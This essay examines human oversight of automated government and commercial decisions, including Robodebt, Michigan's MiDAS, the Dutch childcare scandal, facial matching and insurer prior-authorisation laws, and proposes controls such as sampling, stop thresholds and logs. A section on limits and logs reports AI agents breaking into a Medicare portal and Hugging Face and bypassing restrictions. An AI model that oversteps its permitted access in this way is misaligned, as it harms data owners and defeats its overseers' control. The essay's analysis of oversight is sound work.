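Suppose, for simplicity, that her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. The program calculates that she should have received only A$200 a fortnight and claims back A$400 from each of 13 payments, or A$5,200. With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the demand comes to A$5,720, although every payment she received was correct.

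The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compared Robodebt with earlier practice (overview on the law blog barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, chosen because an overpayment seemed likely and the discrepancy was large. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for exact pay details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as correct unless the person disproved it. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

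Many people could not disprove their debts. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about income from up to five years before. Some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people had got in touch, so officials had reason to expect that most people would end up with averaged incomes. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. *Introduction and background*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, counts at least 200,000 people affected between November 2016 and March 2017.

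Putting staff back into the process would not have been enough. In 2015, before the online system opened, employees handled cases by hand and also used the employers' figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. The fault was in the rule they applied, because the Social Security Act required the department to use what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the Act. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

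Robodebt also continued despite the outside checks that supporters of appeals and institutional oversight rely on. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted him against their critics for years. Members of the administrative appeals tribunal cancelled a number of debts because averaging income could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but continued to average income in other cases. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other claimants could not learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court.

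The appeals helped only the people who brought them, which is all that a right to human review normally guarantees. Other people paid because the debt notices did not explain the sum and they could not work out what the department had done.

The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Class-action members shared about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will start receiving money in mid-2028, almost 12 years after the mass letters began. No payment can make up for the worst consequences. By January 2017, newspapers had already reported that a young man had killed himself.

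### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS decide some fraud cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed both groups, which provides rare evidence on supervision because authorities normally handle all cases of one kind the same way, and few review tens of thousands of past decisions.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how the program worked. When the program detected a discrepancy in someone's record, it sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not answer within ten days, the program determined that they had committed fraud.

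The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

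If the reversal rate for the computer's findings had also been 44 per cent, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false accusations. Many accounts, including Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), give the computer's error rate as 93 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

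The investigators may not account for the whole gap between 85 and 44 per cent, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The agency did not say how it chose which cases to refer. If it sent investigators the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer of their findings would have been wrong anyway. The table also leaves out people whom an investigator cleared before any penalty, and 4,955 cases that went to appeal.

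A rough calculation suggests that it mattered which cases were referred. Suppose the referred cases initially had the same share of false accusations as the others, 85 in every 100, and that investigators dropped some of these but none of the 15 correct ones. To bring the share of false accusations down to 44 per cent, they would have had to drop about 73 of the 85. Few reviewers in experiments come close to that. If they had caught 40 per cent of the errors, like the reviewer in the earlier thousand-case example, 77 per cent of the remaining findings would still have been false. Either Michigan's investigators were unusually good, perhaps because they could contact the claimant, or the cases they received included fewer false accusations to begin with.

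People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency reported that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The fraud finding mattered a great deal to them because Michigan could add a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Someone who had received $1,000 by mistake might have to pay $5,000.

Interim figures from May 2017 suggest that staff did little to stop one error, the averaging of wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covered 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of them. In 72 per cent of those reversals, it had averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Australia did later. Reversals involving averaging therefore made up about a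 third of all the cases, and without them the agency would have reversed only about 13 per cent. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the practice. Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

It is also unclear when the staff stepped in. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes them only as involved "later", so some may have looked at a case after the finding had taken effect. Michigan's record supports the view that a person can correct mistakes by contacting the claimant, but it is much weaker evidence that a person applying the program's own rule will notice that the rule is wrong.

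According to STPP (2024), a public-policy programme at the University of Michigan, the automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and those who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings at the agency.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Employees took part throughout the Dutch scandal, and the harm was at least as severe. The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, and the parents pay the rest. The tax office interpreted the law as all or nothing. If parents who had received €12,000 could not prove they had paid the last €400 of their own share, they had to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

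*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the Dutch tax office chose which childcare benefit applications to check. From 2013, it used a model that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An employee then examined the applications with the highest scores without being told why they had scored so high. The employee would often find missing papers, because many families have gaps in several years of childcare receipts. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a small gap was enough for the office to reclaim the whole benefit. The check therefore tended to confirm the high score, even if the score was partly due to the family's nationality.

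Parents could also come under suspicion without being flagged by the model. Tax office staff investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the allowances of all their customers, including parents who had done nothing wrong. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on her advice. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation, many after losing homes, jobs or marriages.

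Article 22 of the GDPR would have done little for these families, because an official had handled their files.

### Newer cases in welfare and policing

Australia had a similar but smaller scandal after Robodebt ended. Job seekers there must attend appointments and apply for jobs, and those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose their benefit. Until 2022, officials had to impose this penalty once they had established these facts. Parliament then changed the law so that officials had to consider the person's circumstances first and could decide not to impose the penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had updated the computer system, so it kept cancelling benefits automatically. It cancelled 964 people's benefits before the government suspended such cancellations in July 2024, and another 45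 people's under a related rule after that.

People made the earlier decisions in this process, such as whether someone had a reasonable excuse. Automation replaced only the last step, in which an official might have spared someone who had no excuse but would have lost their home. Some of the 964 would probably have lost their benefit under a proper decision too, though nobody can now tell which. The two agencies did not catch the error in their quality checks. The responsible department also had a separate legal duty to set up a framework of digital protections, but had not done so three years later.

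The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government responded with A$44 million in new funding, largely for human decision-makers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the employment department (DEWR) also promised to remove automated decisions where the law requires a person to decide, and to compensate those most likely to have suffered. The welfare campaign group ACOSS (2025) points out that the Ombudsman had judged the government's earlier approach to redress unfair.

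Michigan's welfare department has started to use AI again, this time with staff in charge. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes a tool that helps employees review food-aid cases line by line before the state pays. A new federal law makes states cover part of the cost of food aid based on how often they pay the wrong amount. This error rate leaves out households that a state wrongly turns away. An employee who is unsure about a case could therefore protect the state's budget by refusing it, and the tool might make refusals more likely if it mostly points out reasons for doubt. The state could check this by counting how often the tool leads to a higher payment and how often to a lower one.

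British police use facial recognition software to compare photographs of suspects with custody pictures, and officers check the possible matches. In December 2025 the Home Office released unusually clear figures on the software's bias, from tests by the National Physical Laboratory. At one setting, a search for someone who was not in the database wrongly produced a match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. In 10,000 such searches for each group, officers would have to reject 4 false matches for white people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people. If they accepted one in ten by mistake, they would wrongly pursue 55 Black people, 40 Asian people and perhaps one white person. This outcome would be discriminatory even though the officers were equally careful with everyone.

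### What went wrong

An unlawful rule did the most damage in Robodebt, and unlawful rules also account for many of Michigan's reversals. For the 964 job seekers, the program still applied a law that had since changed. By contrast, the courts upheld the Dutch rule for years. Although it was extremely harsh, an official who applied it in 2016 could cite a judgment in her favour.

Bad data made things worse. Robodebt sometimes counted the same job twice because an employer's name did not match, or deleted income people had already declared. In Michigan, 7.5 per cent of the interim reversals involved information that arrived after the decision. Such mistakes happen in every large database, and they do little harm if someone checks with the person affected before acting on the data.

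A biased model played a clear part in only two of these systems, the Dutch risk model and the British face-matching software. Robodebt averaged everyone's income by the same formula, which hit people with fluctuating earnings hardest. That unfairness came from the rule itself, not from anything the software had learned. Tests for bias between groups can be useful for other systems, but they might not have detected this problem.

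These faults harmed people on a mass scale because authorities reversed the burden of proof. Australia had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, and the data had the same misleading differences, but an officer had to investigate before anyone owed money. Under Robodebt, silence or a missing payslip counted as proof, so people could be given a debt because a letter went to the wrong address or an employer had gone bankrupt. Michigan's questionnaires and the Dutch demand for complete receipts reversed the burden in the same way.

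Finally, many people had no appeal they could use. Some Australians first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and publication of the business rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also wanted the appeals body to publish important first-instance decisions and the authorities to have a system for identifying them, so that one person's successful appeal could help others. The Commission also wanted a body to audit automated decisions. This resembles the institutional oversight that Green recommends, though the audits would take place after launch, later than the impact assessments in his first stage.

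### Benefits without an application

Automation has also helped people get benefits they were already legally entitled to. When a child is born in Austria, the registry office sends the details to the tax office, which since 2015 has normally paid the family allowance without an application. In the United States, school districts match their pupil lists with food-aid records and give free school meals to children on both lists. Parents no longer miss out because they can't read the form or have never heard of the programme.

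Nobody needs to approve each of these payments, because the records show who is eligible and most mistakes favour the family. Giving 100 children free lunches by mistake, for example, costs little. The usual application process has to stay open for children whom the match misses.

A harder case comes from Togo, where the government wanted to send cash to poor people during the Covid-19 pandemic but had no full register of incomes. Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, tested a model that estimated poverty from patterns of mobile-phone use. It wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer eligible people than the government's other practical option, which was to pay either everyone in the poorest areas or people there in certain occupations. But it would have excluded 9 to 35 per cent more than a complete register, and people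 without a phone could not benefit. The model helped because the other available option was poor, so its results are not a good reason to give up building a register.

Automatic payment is safe only if the state is lenient about its own mistakes. The Dutch childcare allowance reached parents quickly because the tax office paid in advance and checked later, but the repayments it then demanded ruined many of them. A state that grants money by computer should not be able to reclaim it years later from someone who accepted it in good faith, at least not until a human official has checked whether that person can repay it.

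### Evidence of abuses, found and lost

Human-rights organisations also use AI in their own work. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for the Pursuit of Human Rights*, Wildi, Braizat and Evrard (2024) describe ten uses, including finding areas where many girls are out of school, following media coverage of death-penalty cases worldwide, and detecting objects in satellite images. Another use is comparing online files with a list of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, so that investigators can report copies without having to look at each one. The examples come from desk research and interviews, and are better evidence of what people have tried than of how often the tools were right. Wildi and colleagues also warn of inaccurate results, bias and misuse.

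Software can save investigators a great deal of time. Suppose they have 40,000 short videos from a war, and 200 of them show a banned weapon. Software picks out 1,000 videos, including 180 of the 200. At two minutes each, people can watch the selection in about 33 hours, compared with more than 1,300 hours for the whole collection. They still verify everything they publish. People probably would not have watched the 20 videos the software missed anyway, but if the software selects no videos from a village, the organisation must not treat that as proof that nothing happened there.

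The same technology can destroy this evidence. Social media companies use software to remove violent and extremist material, often before any user has reported it. In 2017, after YouTube introduced new software of this kind, thousands of videos of the war in Syria disappeared, many posted by activists recording attacks on civilians. In *"Video Unavailable"*, Human Rights Watch (2020) checked the online material it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 11 per cent was gone. Users may have deleted some of it themselves, and the companies don't publish enough information to show which posts they removed.

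These videos can serve as evidence in court. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, that relied on videos of executions posted on social media. Appeals against a video's removal often come too late or not at all, because the person who filmed it may be dead, in prison or in hiding.

Hiring more moderators would not solve this by itself. A moderator may be right to remove a video of an execution, since children could watch it and the killers may have posted it as propaganda, but erasing the only copy is a mistake. Platforms could hide such material from the public and keep it, with its date and source, for courts and investigators who ask for it. They would need rules on who may have access, because a government could use the archive to identify whoever filmed the video.

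### What a reviewer could have stopped

A reviewer who could talk to the people concerned could have prevented many of the individual errors. One phone call to the woman with the A$5,720 debt would have established that she lost her job in the middle of the year. The reviewer would have needed time to make the call and authority to cancel the debt. A reviewer could also have stopped some false face matches, and the law required one for the 964 job seekers.

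An official reviewing individual files could not have removed income averaging. Staff in Australia and Michigan were required to apply it, just as Dutch officials were required to apply the all-or-nothing rule. The reviewer would also have struggled to see bias in single files. Someone with power over the whole system had to change the rule or stop the program, and Palmen, who understood what was wrong, lacked that power.

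Human review would also have limited Robodebt by slowing it down. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them, so a court could have ruled against averaging long before most people received a letter. Requiring a person's approval has this advantage even if that person notices nothing wrong. But it would delay correct decisions just as much, so it makes more sense for debts and penalties than for family allowances or school meals.

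Stopping these systems earlier would have helped most. The Royal Commission thought that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, when about 100,000 people had debts based on averaged income. The government continued for almost three more years. In Michigan, even a small check would have revealed the problem. If about 85 per cent of the computer's fraud findings were wrong from the start, a random sample of 50 early findings should have contained around 42 mistakes. But whoever reviewed them would have had to apply the law. An employee who followed the agency's own practice would have averaged the wages again and passed many of the mistakes as correct.

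## Oversight designs for each setting

Robodebt ran for years after people had found its fault, so oversight has to ensure that someone notices a fault and that the system then stops. No single control does this. Reading a sample of decisions will probably reveal a common error but can easily miss a rare one, and appeals rarely correct wrongful approvals. A hospital, advertiser or benefits office therefore has to combine controls so that one can catch what another misses.

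### Staged release

A staged release limits how many people a new system can harm while it is unproven. In Utah, physicians at first approve every AI prescription renewal before it is issued, later review renewals after they are issued, and finally review only a sample. The first stage catches common errors, but physicians have to review more cases to rule out rarer ones.

If a share *p* of decisions contain a serious error, the chance that *n* random decisions contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate, which for small rates is close to:

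upper limit = 3 / *n*

With no serious errors, the limit is 3 per cent for 100 cases, 1.2 per cent for 250 and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. A system that handles 1,000 renewals a month could therefore pass a 250-case stage without a serious error and still issue up to 12 dangerous renewals every month. One serious error among the 250 cases would raise the limit to about 1.9 per cent.

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but it may also be higher if reviewers miss errors. If they catch only 40 per cent, a clean record in 250 cases provides no more evidence than 100 perfectly checked ones, and the limit goes back up to 3 per cent. The formula also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones. A company could pass sooner by recruiting healthy 40-year-olds with one prescription each, so it should have to pass separately for older patients and for riskier drugs.

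### Random sampling

Once a system acts alone, checking a random sample of its decisions can reveal errors that nobody reports. For example, if a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 0.5 per cent are seriously wrong, about five faulty prescriptions go out each month. A physician who reviews a random 10 per cent has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of having at least one faulty prescription in that month's sample. Over six months the chance rises to 95 per cent, but by then about 30 faulty prescriptions have gone out, and on average the physician has not reviewed 27 of them.

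This assumes she recognises every error she reads. The table shows what happens if she doesn't, or if she reads more or fewer files.

| Files read each month | Errors she recognises | Chance of finding one in the first month | Months until the chance is 95% | Faulty prescriptions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | All | 39% | 6 | 30 |
| 100 | 40% | 18% | 15 | 75 |
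| 50 | All | 22% | 12 | 60 |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 150 |

The physician's chance of finding an error depends more on how many files she reads than on what percentage. If the service grows to 10,000 prescriptions a month and she still reads 100, that chance stays the same, but about 300 faulty prescriptions will have gone out after six months.

She can find errors sooner if she knows where to look. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prescriptions are for anti-clotting drugs, and these contain three of the five errors on average. If she reads all 100, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding an error in the first month, but she will never find the errors in the other 900. If she reads 80 of them and 20 chosen at random from the rest, the chance is still 92 per cent, and she might also discover a problem nobody expected.

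Reviewers may also work better with a specific goal than with only a batch of outputs to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or judge borderline cases. The workshops recorded what participants thought of the work, not how many errors they caught, so the findings are weak evidence about accuracy.

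An employer can find out which row of the table applies by planting errors. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in its guide to human oversight. In its example, insulin pump software proposes a dose that doesn't suit the patient's blood values, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. The agency would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. But doctors who know they are taking a test will probably concentrate harder than usual. If reviewers read prescriptions after they are issued, the employer could safely add a fictitious patient to the sample, because nobody would receive the tablets.

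### Stop thresholds

Finding errors protects patients only if somebody acts on them. Whoever oversees the system should decide in advance how many errors will stop it.

Suppose the regulator accepts an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and a faulty update then raises the actual rate to 3 per cent. A physician reads 100 random files a month and recognises every error in them.

| Errors in the monthly sample that stop the system | Chance of a needless stop in a month at 0.5% | Chance of a stop in the first month at 3% |
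|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 95% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 1% | 58% |

A threshold of two looks like a sensible compromise for prescriptions. It would stop a system that was working properly about once a year and probably catch the faulty update within a month, though about 30 faulty prescriptions would go out in that month. It is much worse at catching a gradual decline. If the error rate rose only to 1 per cent, the threshold would stop the system about one month in four, so the physician should also keep a running total for the year.

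The right threshold for switching a system off depends on what happens while it is off. AESIA wants every high-risk system to have an immediate off switch and a continuity plan for restoring the service. A needless stop leads to some overtime if physicians can take over the prescription renewals for a week, but patients run out of tablets if they cannot. Stopping a benefits office's automated debt letters does much less harm, so the threshold there can be lower.

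Sampling will usually miss a very rare but severe injury, so one confirmed case should pause the system whatever the sample shows, as Utah's agreement with Nolla requires.

### Escalation

When an AI decides which cases to escalate to a human, it catches the dangers its designers foresaw but misses the mistakes it makes confidently, such as treating a patient's dizziness as unimportant. Patients and pharmacists should therefore be able to escalate a case too, as they can in Utah.

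A physician also has to be available to take each escalated case. If the system escalates 200 of 1,000 cases a month and each takes ten minutes, physicians need about 33 hours a month. If the company pays for only 20 hours, they handle 120 cases and 80 people wait. After three months, 240 people are waiting, and the company will be tempted to shorten the queue by making the system escalate fewer cases.

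### Letting AI approve but not refuse

One-way automation is a form of escalation in which the system may approve a request, but only a person may refuse it. Several American states now have laws along these lines for health insurers, which often will not pay for a treatment unless the doctor first gets their approval, known as prior authorisation.

More insurers report using or exploring AI for approvals than for refusals. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 93 insurance companies. Of those selling individual major medical insurance, 68 per cent used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, and 12 per cent used or were exploring it to deny them.

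Iowa's law, which took effect in July 2026, is a clear example of the one-way rule. According to the National Law Review, AI may review a request first, but it may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified human reviewer must make any denial or downgrade. Since June, Washington has allowed only licensed health professionals to deny requests on these grounds. Insurers there must also report each year on denials that involved AI, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

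Letting AI approve requests and sending the rest to physicians can save a lot of work. Suppose AI approves 800 of 1,000 requests and physicians read the other 200. At ten minutes each, the physicians need about 33 hours instead of 167. If eight of the approvals were mistakes, the insurer, which chose the software, pays for eight treatments it could have refused, and the patients get what their doctors ordered.

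The rule is easy to evade if "sole basis" means only that a physician signed the denial. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a federal case against a company that allegedly denied claims automatically and in bulk, without judging whether each treatment was necessary. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement with a compensation fund. Arizona's wording is stricter because, according to the American Medical Association, it requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. A regulator would still need to check how long the director spent on each file.

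An insurer can also downcode a claim, which means approving it but paying less, for example by treating a long consultation as a short one. A 2026 Indiana law bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims that no provider or billing professional has reviewed.

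Many patients fall outside these laws. KFF points out that most workers with employer insurance are in plans their employer funds itself, and federal law probably overrides state AI rules for those plans. Most of the state laws also cover only decisions about medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer says the policy excludes a treatment. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers "cumbersome", which could remove some of these protections.

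Even a system that never refuses anyone can discriminate. If it immediately approves 90 per cent of requests from one group but only 70 per cent from another, people in the second group are three times as likely to wait for a physician's review. They may all get approval eventually, but some will get treatment late. An insurer should therefore compare waiting times as well as refusals across groups.

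### When approval does the harm

Doctronic's system also follows a one-way rule, since it either approves a renewal or passes the case to a physician. The rule protects patients when insurers follow it, but it does little to protect them from careless prescribing, because a mistaken renewal can injure the patient, whereas an insurer's mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money.

Designers should automate only the side of a decision where mistakes are less harmful and easier to undo, and leave the other side to a person. A benefits system could start payments automatically, but a person would have to decide to stop them. Face-recognition software could discard a possible match, but officers would have to confirm a match by other means before questioning anybody. An advertising system could block a loan advert without review but would need a compliance officer's approval to publish it.

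Approving an application can also harm the applicant. A lender that approves loans automatically may push people into debts they cannot repay. Some decisions are unsafe to automate whichever way they go. A child-welfare office, for example, can leave a child with a violent parent or take one from a safe home.

### Limits on access and action

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser, and can do harm on the way to a correct answer. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. A reviewer who read only the agent's spending report might have found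 every figure correct and missed the breach.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a commercial product would behave this way. But there have been other incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving agents that acted in unintended ways.

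Technical limits can prevent some of this harm before there is anything to review. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish control over the data a system may access from control over its inferences, tools and actions. For example, a prescribing system may need to read a patient's medication list but doesn't need to change it. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), also warns about excessive access and automated actions without adequate safeguards.

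A separate program has to enforce these limits, because a model instructed not to prescribe opioids may still prescribe them. The program can reject any prescription for a drug outside the permitted list, whatever the model outputs. An advertiser could cap daily spending in the same way, and a benefits office could let its software draft debt letters but give it no means of sending them.

A limit on volume helps even when nobody knows what will go wrong. Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. If the department had capped the first three months at 100 a week, it would have sent about 1,300 letters, few enough for staff to phone everyone who got one.

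But limits cannot stop a system from making a bad choice among permitted actions. Amlodipine is on the list of drugs Doctronic may renew, so only a check of the patient's symptoms would protect the man who felt dizzy. Limits can also fail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Medicare agent bypassed restrictions and the government is asking why its systems did not detect the breach.

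### Logs and incident reports

Logs let investigators reconstruct what a system did. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did, so that an employer can see where the two differed. In the Medicare case, a log of the agent's steps would show much more than its finished report.

Logs are useful only if someone reviews them. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In October the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records for similar incidents. A smaller company could not afford that, so it needs automatic alerts for a few forbidden actions, such as an attempt to open another patient's file.

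An incident report passes the warning to people outside the company. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by e-mailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the e-mail about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office and the main cyber-security officials heard nine days after it was sent. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it now thought it better to report early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the e-mail.

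A reporting rule should therefore set a deadline, name who receives the report and allow the first report to be incomplete. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that can penalise companies. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents.

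Which incidents such a duty covers will depend on how it is written. In another case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said this did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. A company also can't report harm it doesn't know about, such as an injury from a fall that the patient never connects with a renewed prescription.

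### Re-testing after a change

When a company updates its model, it can check the new version by running it on 1,000 old cases. If the new version makes the same decision as the old one in 970, physicians need to read only the 30 that differ, which takes an hour and a half at three minutes each.

Comparing the new version with the old one on past patient records catches new errors, but not those both versions make. It also works poorly for a system that interviews patients, because the new version may ask questions the old one didn't, and the records won't contain the answers. After a substantial update, the system should therefore return to an earlier stage, in which a physician checks new patients before their prescriptions go out.

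AESIA advises particular care when new data or a new model goes into a system. A benefits office should also test its system again after every relevant legal amendment or court ruling, because in the Australian job-seeker scheme the software stayed the same when the law changed.

### Notice and human appeal

If a notice shows the data and the calculation, the person affected can often spot an error that no reviewer could see in the file. But even good notices reach only some people. Suppose an office sends 1,000 wrong debt letters. If 60 per cent of recipients open theirs in time, half of those realise it is wrong, and half of those appeal, the office hears from 150. The other 850 debts stand unless a successful appeal makes the office check other cases for the same fault.

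Appeals can also take too long. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare, patients allege, but have not proved, that the insurer used a faulty AI model to override their doctors and deny care to elderly people. In February 2025, the court let part of the case proceed without making them finish Medicare's appeals process first, because the delay could cause irreparable harm. A benefits office can reduce this risk by continuing payments until a human reviewer has decided the appeal.

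### Controls for the three settings

In the table, **E** marks a control that experiments, audits or inquiries directly support, and **J** marks one that rests mainly on judgement. All the numerical thresholds are judgements. The arithmetic shows what they would catch, but not how much harm people should accept.

| | Marketing | Healthcare | Human-rights settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the operator show before release? | For jobs and housing, a test of who actually sees the adverts (E). For loans, medicines and children's products, a person's approval of each complete advert (J). For ordinary goods, true claims in every combination of text and picture (J). | Good results on the same task with similar patients (E). No serious error in 250 reviewed cases for each drug group, and in 1,000 before sampling replaces full review (J). | Independent legal advice that the rule is lawful (E).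 A test of how many planted errors the reviewers catch (E). Approval by an elected body for high-stakes uses (J). |
| Who reviews what? | An outside auditor compares the audiences for job and housing adverts (E). The advertiser's staff read a weekly sample of what the system published (J). | A clinician whom the company does not employ reads every early case (J), then at least 100 files a month, mostly for riskier drugs (J). | A caseworker contacts the person before any debt, penalty or refusal (E). The system may start payments alone if the records are reliable (J). |
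| When must the system stop? | After one false claim about a health risk or the cost of a loan (J). A platform holds a suspected fraudster's adverts until a person has checked the business (J). | After one severe injury that the system may have caused, or two serious errors in a monthly sample of 100 (J). After a substantial model change, it returns to full review (J). | When a court or tribunal rejects the rule it applies (E). When a random sample of 50 decisions contains three serious errors (J). |
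| How does a person get redress? | The seller refunds purchases that a false advert caused (J). A regulator acts for people who never saw a job or housing advert (E). | The patient can reach a clinician the same day (J). The company accepts liability and cannot disclaim it (J). | The notice shows the calculation (E). Payments continue during an appeal (J). A successful appeal leads to a search for similar cases (E). |
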